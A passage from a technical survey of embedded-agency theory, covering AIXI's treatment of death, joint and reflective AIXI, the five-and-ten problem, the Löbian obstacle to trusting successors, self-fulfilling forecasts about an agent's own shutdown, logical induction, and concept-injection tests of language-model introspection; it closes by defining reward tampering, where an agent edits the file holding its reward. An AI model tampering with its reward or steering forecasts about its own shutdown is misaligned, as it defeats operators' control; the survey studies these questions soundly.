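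Whether zero is a bad outcome depends on the other rewards. Take an agent that knows its environment, has a discount rate of 0.5, and can either carry on as before or cut its own power:

| Range of rewards | Value of carrying on | Value of cutting its own power | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 per step, or 1.6 in total | 0 | Carries on |
| −1 to 0 | −0.2 per step, or −0.4 in total | 0 | Cuts its power |

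The second row comes from subtracting 1 from every reward in the first. In ordinary reinforcement learning such a shift changes no decisions, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it can change them, because the value of death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues prove a general result for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, the agent takes such an action. If no reward is negative, it avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value. They suggest that a negative reward range could serve as a tripwire, making an agent destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

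Designers normally choose the range of rewards for convenience, and one might express an electricity bill as a negative number without thinking much about it. Adding an explicit death state with its own reward removes the problem, but the designers then have to decide how bad death should be.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. They offer an alternative reading in which a program that stops producing percepts has only stopped making predictions, and the agent is completely ignorant of what comes next. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the agent's beliefs amount to a set of probability distributions.

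They give an example with two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and is safe, while action 2 earns 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 count for 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$$

and always choosing action 2 is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

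because each reward now also depends on surviving that long. The safe action is better.

If zero is the lowest possible reward, the two readings agree on such sums, because an agent that plans for the worst continuation also assumes it will get zero reward. They differ when rewards can be negative. The worst continuation is then a long run of bad rewards, and subtracting a constant from all rewards lowers its value too. An agent that reads missing probability as ignorance and plans for the worst therefore has no reason to prefer the breaker just because its rewards are negative. So the suicidal behaviour depends on how the agent interprets the missing probability as well as on the reward range.

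Learning can also make an agent underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. The first says that each step carries a 10 percent risk of death. The second makes the same predictions but without that risk. Every step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 50 steps the odds are about 1 to 194, even if the risky hypothesis is true. Only dying could count as evidence for the risk, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course of action it actually takes goes to zero in any computable environment, however dangerous. But an agent that always stays away from a cliff edge may go on believing that jumping is fatal, since it never gets the misleading evidence of having survived a jump.

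This only partly answers the anvil problem, because it shows that AIXI can avoid a death it already expects, but not how it would come to expect one before the anvil falls. Bensinger adds that a program that stops is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a prediction of a world without AIXI. The machine-room agent's operators care about what happens to the racks after their agent fails, but in this model nothing happens after that. The model also covers only total loss, whereas a corrupted weights file may leave the agent running and receiving percepts but choosing actions by a different rule.

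A change to how AIXI treats its own past might let it predict what an anvil would do to its hardware. The usual definition takes the record of past actions as given. In the modified version, the agent recomputes what it would have done at each earlier step and compares this with what it sees itself having done. If engineers interfere harmlessly with its hardware, the two will sometimes differ. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* argues that the agent would then correctly learn that the environment can affect whether its actuators follow its policy. A simple physical law that explains these small disturbances would also predict that an anvil causes a large and permanent one.

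This only works if the agent can observe its own actions and if someone interferes with its hardware in ways it can learn from. It also assumes that the agent can recompute its past choices perfectly, which no real machine could do. If an approximate version of the agent gained computing power, it would find its older choices poor and might attribute them to interference rather than to its earlier lack of computing power.

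### Joint AIXI

A more direct change is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take actions as free inputs and predict only the percepts that follow. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses "joint AIXI", which uses a single distribution to predict the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Researchers had mostly assumed that this approach would fail, but had not proved it.

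Let $\nu_i$ be the hypotheses and $w_i$ their initial weights. Joint AIXI's prediction of the next percept is

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_i w_i(h,a)\, \nu_i(e \mid h, a), \qquad w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(h,a)}$$

A hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, including the action under consideration. Suppose hypothesis A gives probability 0.9 to the machine-room agent opening a valve, hypothesis B gives it 0.1, and the agent has so far given them equal weight. When the agent considers opening the valve, it treats that choice as evidence about which world it is in, so it raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and predicts the consequences mostly according to A.

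Wyeth and Hutter test this design in a very simple environment. The agent sends a bit, 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same bit as the reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because the rule is one of its hypotheses and always predicts the reward correctly.

Joint AIXI may not learn it. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that, for some sequence of actions, the probability that the joint distribution assigns to the correct next bit falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. The probability of the whole correct history is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so it goes to zero, though the agent may still predict most individual bits well. If the agent gave the correct bit a probability of 0.8 on just twenty occasions, the product would already be down to about 1 percent.

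The missing part of the probability is assigned to neither bit, as we can see by normalising the distribution, which means dividing each probability by the total so that they add up to 1. Suppose joint AIXI gives 0.70 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, with 0.29 missing. After normalisation the correct bit has $0.70/0.71$, or about 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version learns every deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction continues. Its probability for the correct bit therefore approaches 1. This requires the wrong bit's share to become negligible, so nearly all of the shortfall in the original version must be missing probability. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI on this sequence would never stop expecting to die, even though the environment is harmless.

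Wyeth and Hutter think normalisation is unlikely to also work in environments with an element of chance, but the problem is still open. This is a serious restriction for a machine room, where electricity demand and component failures are at best partly predictable.

The negative result is also limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because joint AIXI's own choices don't come from the distribution it uses for prediction, so no standard theorem guarantees that it will learn to predict them. In a real run, joint AIXI's policy would pick the actions, and it may never produce the harmful sequence. In the echo environment, the best policy is to send 1 every time. The history would then be all 1s, which a simplicity-weighted predictor learns easily, but the harmful sequence has to be uncomputable. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would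 settle on the simple policy, so how it behaves in reasonable environments remains unknown.

### Agents that can find themselves among their hypotheses

Several theories put the agent inside its world from the start, but so far none both guarantees that the agent will learn the truth and sets a realistic limit on its computation. The theories with the strongest guarantees restore realizability by making the set of hypotheses large enough to include the agent.

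An agent that can predict itself can also contradict the prediction. Suppose a program queries a predictor about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases. If it returns "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. That probability is on the boundary between "yes" and "no", so neither answer is clearly wrong. With such an oracle, a set of hypotheses can include agents that use the same oracle.

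*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies the oracle to agents that have to predict each other. If the operators ran two machine-room agents, the first would need to predict the second, which would be predicting the first. Each agent's beliefs should include a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the other's actual policy more than zero probability. The paper constructs a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. In a known game that repeats forever, agents with such beliefs come to play close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing policy alone. When the agents don't know the game, the result holds if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting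 as if it were true.

At least one reflective oracle is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than what researchers have shown for AIXI itself, and they call the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness. They acknowledge that its main limitation is the agent's unlimited computation. It is unclear how such an agent would respond to a chance to improve itself, since faster hardware has no obvious value to an agent that can already compute everything it needs.

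Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks only for the best next action and predicts what it will do afterwards, whereas ordinary AIXI works out the best action for every future step. The theory requires the optimal policy to be among those the agent considers possible for itself. The original paper left open which beliefs would satisfy this requirement, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct beliefs that do.

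Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment, so it can't learn anything about the rest of the world from its own behaviour. If it has an identical backup, it therefore ignores good evidence about what the backup will do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues define an agent without this independence, because its beliefs are about whole universes. It gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because most of the first agent's description can be reused for the second. The weighting therefore favours universes in which the agent resembles others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this weighting an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

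They also prove that such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself. These beliefs may be wrong about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. The theory again relies on reflective oracles to obtain the grain of truth for a set of hypotheses that includes all computable universes. It handles mutual prediction very well but, like the oracle theories, does not cover an agent that runs out of memory or time.

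### Agents with limited resources

For space-time embedded intelligence, in which the environment does all of the agent's computing, Orseau and Ring define the value of a history of agent states by the recursion

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's code and memory at step $t$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ from the earlier states. The utility function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to a fixed length.

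The formula contains no actions or observations, and no maximum inside the sum, whereas AIXI's formula has one at every step. Once the program starts, everything it does is part of what the environment does, so the only choice is the programmers' choice of $\pi_1$. The Game of Life agent, for example, has a utility of 1 as long as its "heart" survives. If successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a design whose heart survives each step with probability 0.9 has a value of $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82, while one with a survival probability of 0.5 has a value of about 0.33. If the better design avoids damage by modelling its own body, its higher value comes only from surviving longer, not from the modelling itself.

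Orseau and Ring avoid self-reference by never requiring the agent to reason about itself. A program that does reason about itself is selected only if doing so improves its performance. Their definition also covers every kind of damage to the agent, including partial corruption, because $\rho$ can turn any agent into any other.

The drawback is that nearly everything depends on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework provides no way to compute $\rho$, since it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Soares objects that whoever uses the formula must already have a full set of beliefs about the world, which leaves open the hard part of the problem, how an agent inside the world could arrive at those beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the definition seems to capture every problem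 of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

The framework also doesn't provide a way to build an agent that reasons well about its successors. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises work on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. In one model based on formal logic, they found that a naively designed agent's reasoning can lead it to put off an important task forever.

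Lewandowski and colleagues start from the agent's limits. Their agent is a finite patch of a larger computation, so its capacity can't exceed the number of cells in the patch, and there are always patterns of behaviour that it can't produce. They then ask what such an agent should do with the capacity it has. Their answer is to maximise "interactivity", defined as

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

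where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, either from scratch or given its past ones. An agent that repeats one action scores low, since its future is simple in any case. One that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from experience.

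The paper proves that an agent's best possible interactivity depends on its capacity. It also proves that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal under a practical version of the measure based on prediction errors. In an experiment, networks received only their own previous actions as input and had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Standard deep nonlinear networks soon failed. Deep linear networks, which are much simpler mathematically, continued to succeed, and larger linear networks did better.

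This theory accounts for computational limits, but its objective is unrelated to what the operators want. A machine-room agent could score well by varying its valve settings in intricate, learnable patterns while the racks overheated. The theory also doesn't cover how an agent should protect the cells it is made of.

### Moving or removing the boundary

Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, describe the boundary between agent and environment without assuming that it has one correct place. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell contains the world that results. Different tables can describe the same worlds. In the machine room, the operators could make one table that includes the accounting program in the agent and another that includes it in the environment, then compare what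 the agent can bring about in each.

The tables allow exact definitions of control and observation. An agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. An agent observes a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact, meaning that for any two rows there is a third that gives the same worlds as the first wherever the fact holds and the same worlds as the second wherever it doesn't. An agent therefore can't both control and observe the same fact. If the machine-room agent could both control and observe whether its rack overheats, it could adopt the policy "if the rack overheats, do what guarantees that it doesn't, and otherwise do what guarantees that it does", which has no consistent outcome.

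Cartesian frames take a list of the agent's options as given. They don't represent probabilities, learning or the resources that computation uses, so they can clarify a question about an agent's boundary but don't determine what the agent should believe.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, removes the boundary between agent and environment. The agent's hypotheses cover both the laws of physics and the outputs of computer programs. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which reduces the need for realizability. The theory uses a hypothesis about physics to derive which programs the universe is running. The agent locates itself by finding where its own source code runs, so no input or output channel needs a special status.

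Goals in this theory depend on which programs run and what they output, so the agent can't count the running of an additional program as bad in itself. Kosoy calls this strange restriction the monotonicity principle. A person might well want some computations never to happen, such as a detailed simulation of someone in pain. The basic definitions also ignore how long the agent needs to work out its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter leave the theory out of their comparison because it departs so far from AIXI. Nobody has yet shown how the machine-room agent could use it to decide whether to open a breaker.

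## How can an agent reason about its own choices and its own future reasoning?

An agent deciding whether to open a breaker has to compare opening it with leaving it closed. AIXI can always make such a comparison because its model treats its next action as a free input. An embedded agent's model includes the agent itself, and may already imply which action the agent will take.

Suppose the machine-room agent has studied its own code and is certain that it will leave the breaker closed. Let $A$ be the statement that it opens the breaker and $B$ the statement that the racks overheat. The standard way to evaluate opening the breaker is to work out the probability of $B$ given $A$:

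$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

If an agent is certain that it will leave a breaker closed, its expected utility conditional on opening the breaker is undefined, because that means conditioning on an event with probability 0. Leaving the breaker closed may well be right, but the agent has no way to check. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code automatically has this problem, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including the truth about its next action.

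### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning by proof instead of probability avoids the division by zero but can lead to a worse mistake. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Two short programs describe the situation. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent, A, has the source code of both programs and does the following:

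1. Search for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns $x$, and if A returns 10, then U returns $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, even though the obvious proof has $x = 5$ and $y = 10$, which should lead it to reach the last line and take the ten.

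The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system proves $\Box P \to P$, where $\Box P$ means "$P$ is provable in the system", then it also proves $P$. The system can therefore prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system could assert this about any statement.

Now let $P$ be the statement "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

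1. Suppose $P$ is provable.
2. Then A's search finds a proof of $P$, with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
4. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
5. A does not return 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
6. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. This argument uses only the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too, and it proves $\Box P \to P$.
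7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$.
8. A finds the proof and returns 5.

$P$ is true and its spurious proof contains no mistake, so more thinking can't correct the agent's choice. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking it yields nothing, which is true only because the agent doesn't take it. A learning agent can get stuck in a similar way without proving anything. If it wrongly rates an action as bad, it avoids the action and never sees the evidence that would correct the rating.

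One proposed fix is for the agent to search for short proofs first and act on the first one that establishes the outcome of both actions. In this tiny universe the genuine proof is very short, so the agent takes the ten. But genuine proofs get longer as the universe gets more complicated, while spurious ones hardly do, because they bypass the universe's details. The spurious proof would probably come first in anything like a machine room.

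Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do, because hardware can always fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting estimate may be useless. Suppose the machine-room agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will open a certain valve, and only because of corrupted memory. When it estimates what would happen if it opened the valve, it assumes its memory is corrupt, so it will predict a bad outcome however useful opening the valve would be.

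Designers can instead force the agent to try every action occasionally, at random times it can't predict. It then learns from experience what a ten-dollar bill is worth. In the machine room, this means sometimes actually opening the breaker. From random trials, the agent also learns only what an action does when nobody expects it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing.

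The most direct repair for proof-based agents is to have them act against any proof of what they will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes such an agent, which takes the ten if it finds a proof that it won't. If the formal system is sound, the agent therefore can't find such a proof. It also can't find the spurious proof that taking the ten yields zero. The universe's code shows that taking the ten yields ten, so a proof that it yields zero would amount to a proof that the agent won't take it.

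This works, but it creates a safety problem. Operators would like a proof that the agent never opens the breaker, but if the rule covers that action, the agent would open the breaker upon finding such a proof. The operators would have to prove the claim in a stronger system than the agent uses, or leave opening the breaker off the agent's list of actions.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate, through the same kind of circular reasoning that costs the first agent five dollars. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing a game in which each gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. If "both cooperate" were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate,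 so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Beliefs can also affect their own truth without passing through a deliberate choice. Suppose the machine-room agent publishes a probability $p$ each evening that the operators will switch off its own rack overnight. If $p$ is above one half, a scheduling program moves the rack's jobs elsewhere, and the operators switch off the idle rack with probability 0.9. Otherwise the jobs stay, and they switch it off with probability 0.1. The true probability is then

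$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

An agent's forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. For example, a forecast of 0.6 is wrong if announcing it raises the true probability to 0.9. An agent that noticed the error and revised its forecast would settle on 0.9, but it would have settled on 0.1 if it had started at 0.4. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are fixed points, meaning that $f(p) = p$, where $f(p)$ is the true probability once the agent announces $p$. After years of announcing either one, the agent's record would look perfectly accurate.

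A common way to score forecasts is to penalise the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2$$

and it comes to 0.09 for both fixed points. Accuracy therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either, though one keeps it running on most nights and the other gets it switched off. Suppose the operators switched off idle racks 95 percent of the time instead. A forecast of 0.95 would then have a penalty of only 0.0475, and an agent trained purely for accuracy would bring about its own shutdown because near-certain events are easier to predict. The forecast has become an action, and nothing in the score reflects what the operators want.

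A prediction is "performative" if it influences what it predicts. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the squared penalty, gives a forecaster without such influence the best expected score for reporting the true probability. With influence, a different report can score better. Suppose that a forecast of $p$ makes the event's probability $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. The only self-confirming forecast, or fixed point, is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 1 makes the event 80 percent likely and has an expected penalty of only 0.2, so the agent does better by claiming certainty about something that fails to happen one time in five. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about a smooth influence and scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not a fixed point.

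If operators made a shutdown less likely when its forecast probability was high and more likely when it was low, every forecast could be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road whose builders read the map and deliberately build the road to make the map wrong. Reflective oracles avoid this problem in theory, but no real agent has one.

A more practical approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each response. The forecast "0.9 if the jobs move, 0.1 if they stay" is correct whatever the scheduler does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines how to score such forecasts and proves that no non-constant classical scoring rule is proper in performative settings generally. In one of its examples, the rule rewards correct forecasts about the response that occurs but not about the alternatives. As in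 the ten-dollar problem, nothing checks the agent's beliefs about the option that isn't taken.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that can upgrade itself has to make a judgement about reasoning it hasn't done yet. Suppose the machine-room agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. It can't check the successor's decisions in advance, because the reason for building the successor is that it will find proofs the original can't. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that for every action $a$,

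$$\Box\,\text{safe}(a) \to \text{safe}(a)$$

To approve a successor, the agent must prove, for each action, that if the successor proves the action safe, it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a system that proved all these statements about its own proofs would also prove every action safe, including cutting off the coolant for a week. A sound system therefore can't provide this guarantee, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that the agent can't even affirm that its own reasoning before the change was sound.

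*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) gave the problem its standard form. Agents "tile" if they approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which can then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. The obvious way around the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker formal system, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, and a finite series of systems runs out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found methods that avoid this decline, but considered the puzzle only partly solved, especially for agents that reason with probabilities.

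Later work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein found that proof-based agents do tile in environments about which the agent can prove some basic, convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on this result and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure qualify. It is hard to see how anyone would prove such properties about real pumps and valves.

The 2013 paper on paradoxes of rational agency mentions a simpler option, which is to forbid the successor to act. The successor only searches for proofs, and the original agent checks each one before acting. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, so the agent still benefits from the faster search, but every decision has to wait for the slower original agent to check the proof.

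Another approach is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on self-referring sentences and three properties of provability. First, if the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. Second, it can prove that whenever an implication and its condition are provable, so is the conclusion. Third, it can prove that it has the first property. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have these properties and become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences. It offers two alternatives that avoid the obstacle but have weaker rules for reasoning about one's own beliefs.

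Even without Löb's theorem, no general procedure could sort good upgrades from bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives limits on such procedures from computability theory, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. These limits don't prevent an agent from verifying a particular upgrade, especially a small one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that the agent trust its successor approximately and for a limited period.

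Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so probabilities offer another approach. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without using proof, saying that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The paper studies "updateless" agents, which do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and the world doesn't reward or punish self-modification as such. But we learn little about trust from this result, because the later self has no decisions left to make.

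Demski and colleagues' more interesting theorem covers an agent that makes each choice when it comes up. The agent knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule, not what they will be. Each self-modification can change just one later choice. The theorem also assumes that the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as the true maximum. Demski and colleagues liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and a real agent would rarely have such good estimates. They present these results as mathematical sketches.

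### What logical induction achieves

To reason about its own choices and future reasoning, an agent needs a theory of beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces that requirement with one based on a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell. A slow process keeps proving theorems as trading continues. The agent is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out makes unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

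Suppose the agent kept pricing a long series of statements at 50 cents, and all of them turned out to be true. If a fast program could list them, a trader could buy one share of each and earn 50 cents every time. To satisfy the criterion, the agent has to notice such patterns, often long before anyone proves the individual statements. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this and prove that it has several properties relevant to self-reference:

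- It learns accurate probabilities for statements about its own current probabilities.
- It copes with paradox. Take a series of statements that each say "my price on day $n$ will be below 80 cents". Any price clearly below 80 cents makes the statement true and worth buying, and any price at or above it makes the statement false. The price converges to 80 cents, so close that traders can't tell which side it will fall on.
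- It trusts its future beliefs. Roughly, given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95 percent, it already assigns at least about 95 percent.

The last property resembles what the Löbian obstacle rules out, but the inductor never proves its own soundness. Over time, it becomes confident that its formal system won't produce a contradiction within any computable length of proof, but it never becomes certain that the system is consistent in general.

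It still doesn't solve the problems above. The guarantees hold in the long run or in the limit, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". The trust is also between earlier and later states of one algorithm, so it doesn't cover a successor with different code. The criterion doesn't settle self-fulfilling cases either. The statement "my price will be above 50 cents" is true if its price is near one dollar and false if its price is near zero, and traders can't profit from either price.

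A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions, so it doesn't by itself solve the five-and-ten problem. Demski and colleagues have tried to build an updateless agent on top of one. The inductor's early beliefs are close to arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for an agent that defers to its earliest commitments. At any time, the inductor also has probabilities for only finitely many statements, which don't include a full description of its own beliefs.

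### What language models can report about their internal states

Today's agents mostly run on language models, which don't reason about themselves through formal proofs. They do describe their own thoughts, but training on human writing would teach them to do that whether or not the descriptions were accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested such descriptions by planting known "thoughts" in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To get a pattern representing bread, Lindsey recorded the activations as the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that thoughts might be injected, added such a pattern to the activations at one layer of the network, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

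A trial with one of the 50 test words counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no.

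In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter inserted an out-of-place word into the model's previous answer. When asked about the word, the model answered that it was an accident. When the experimenter also injected the matching concept into the model's activations just before that word, the model answered that the word was intended. So the model uses its earlier internal states to judge whether an output was its own, and anyone who can edit those states can change the judgement.

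Several groups have repeated or extended the injection test in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined the internal workings of a smaller model, and also removed the internal direction that makes it refuse requests. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a model's earlier context and tried adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

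| Study | Model and condition | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not separated | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
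| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen-32B, without and with the document | 0.3% and 39.9% | Measured differently | Up 0.6 points |

The models detect an injected concept much more often than they correctly identify it. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, regardless of which concept the experimenters had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection and identification are separate processes, and that detection carries little information about the injected concept.

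Some of the yes answers also come from the model simply agreeing with the question. At one setting, the injected Qwen model said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At some layers, but not all, it reported its own injection more often than it made any of these false claims. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the yes-or-no question by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in the text and asking where it was. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters could locate injections, but their accuracy was low when the concept word was written at that position instead of injected.

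Training seems to both create the ability to detect a disturbance and hide it. In one family of models, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no real detection until the models were trained on comparisons of better and worse answers. In Gemma, the study traced detection to early features that respond to a disturbance and suppress later features, which by default produce the answer "no". Removing refusal made detection about six times as frequent, so the low rates in the table are partly due to models having learned to deny detecting anything.

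This is still far from the self-reference studied in the theory. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has its complete source code and derives its next action from it. A logical inductor's beliefs about its own probabilities become accurate to any desired precision. The language models in these tests sometimes detect an unusually strong disturbance introduced by an experimenter, and none of the tests requires them to predict a decision or judge a successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that self-improvement would need a faithful model of how the system processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications.

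The injection tests bear more on whether the machine-room agent would notice a fault corrupting its intermediate results. Opus 4.1 missed or misreported about four in five injections even when it was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

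## Will an agent tamper with the physical process that rewards it?

The machine-room agent's reward, like the intermediate results in its network, is a physical signal that events in the room can change. The accounting program writes the reward to a file, where it stays until the learning software reads it. Reward tampering means gaining reward by changing this process instead of doing the intended task. Tampering could be much easier for the machine-room agent than saving electricity.

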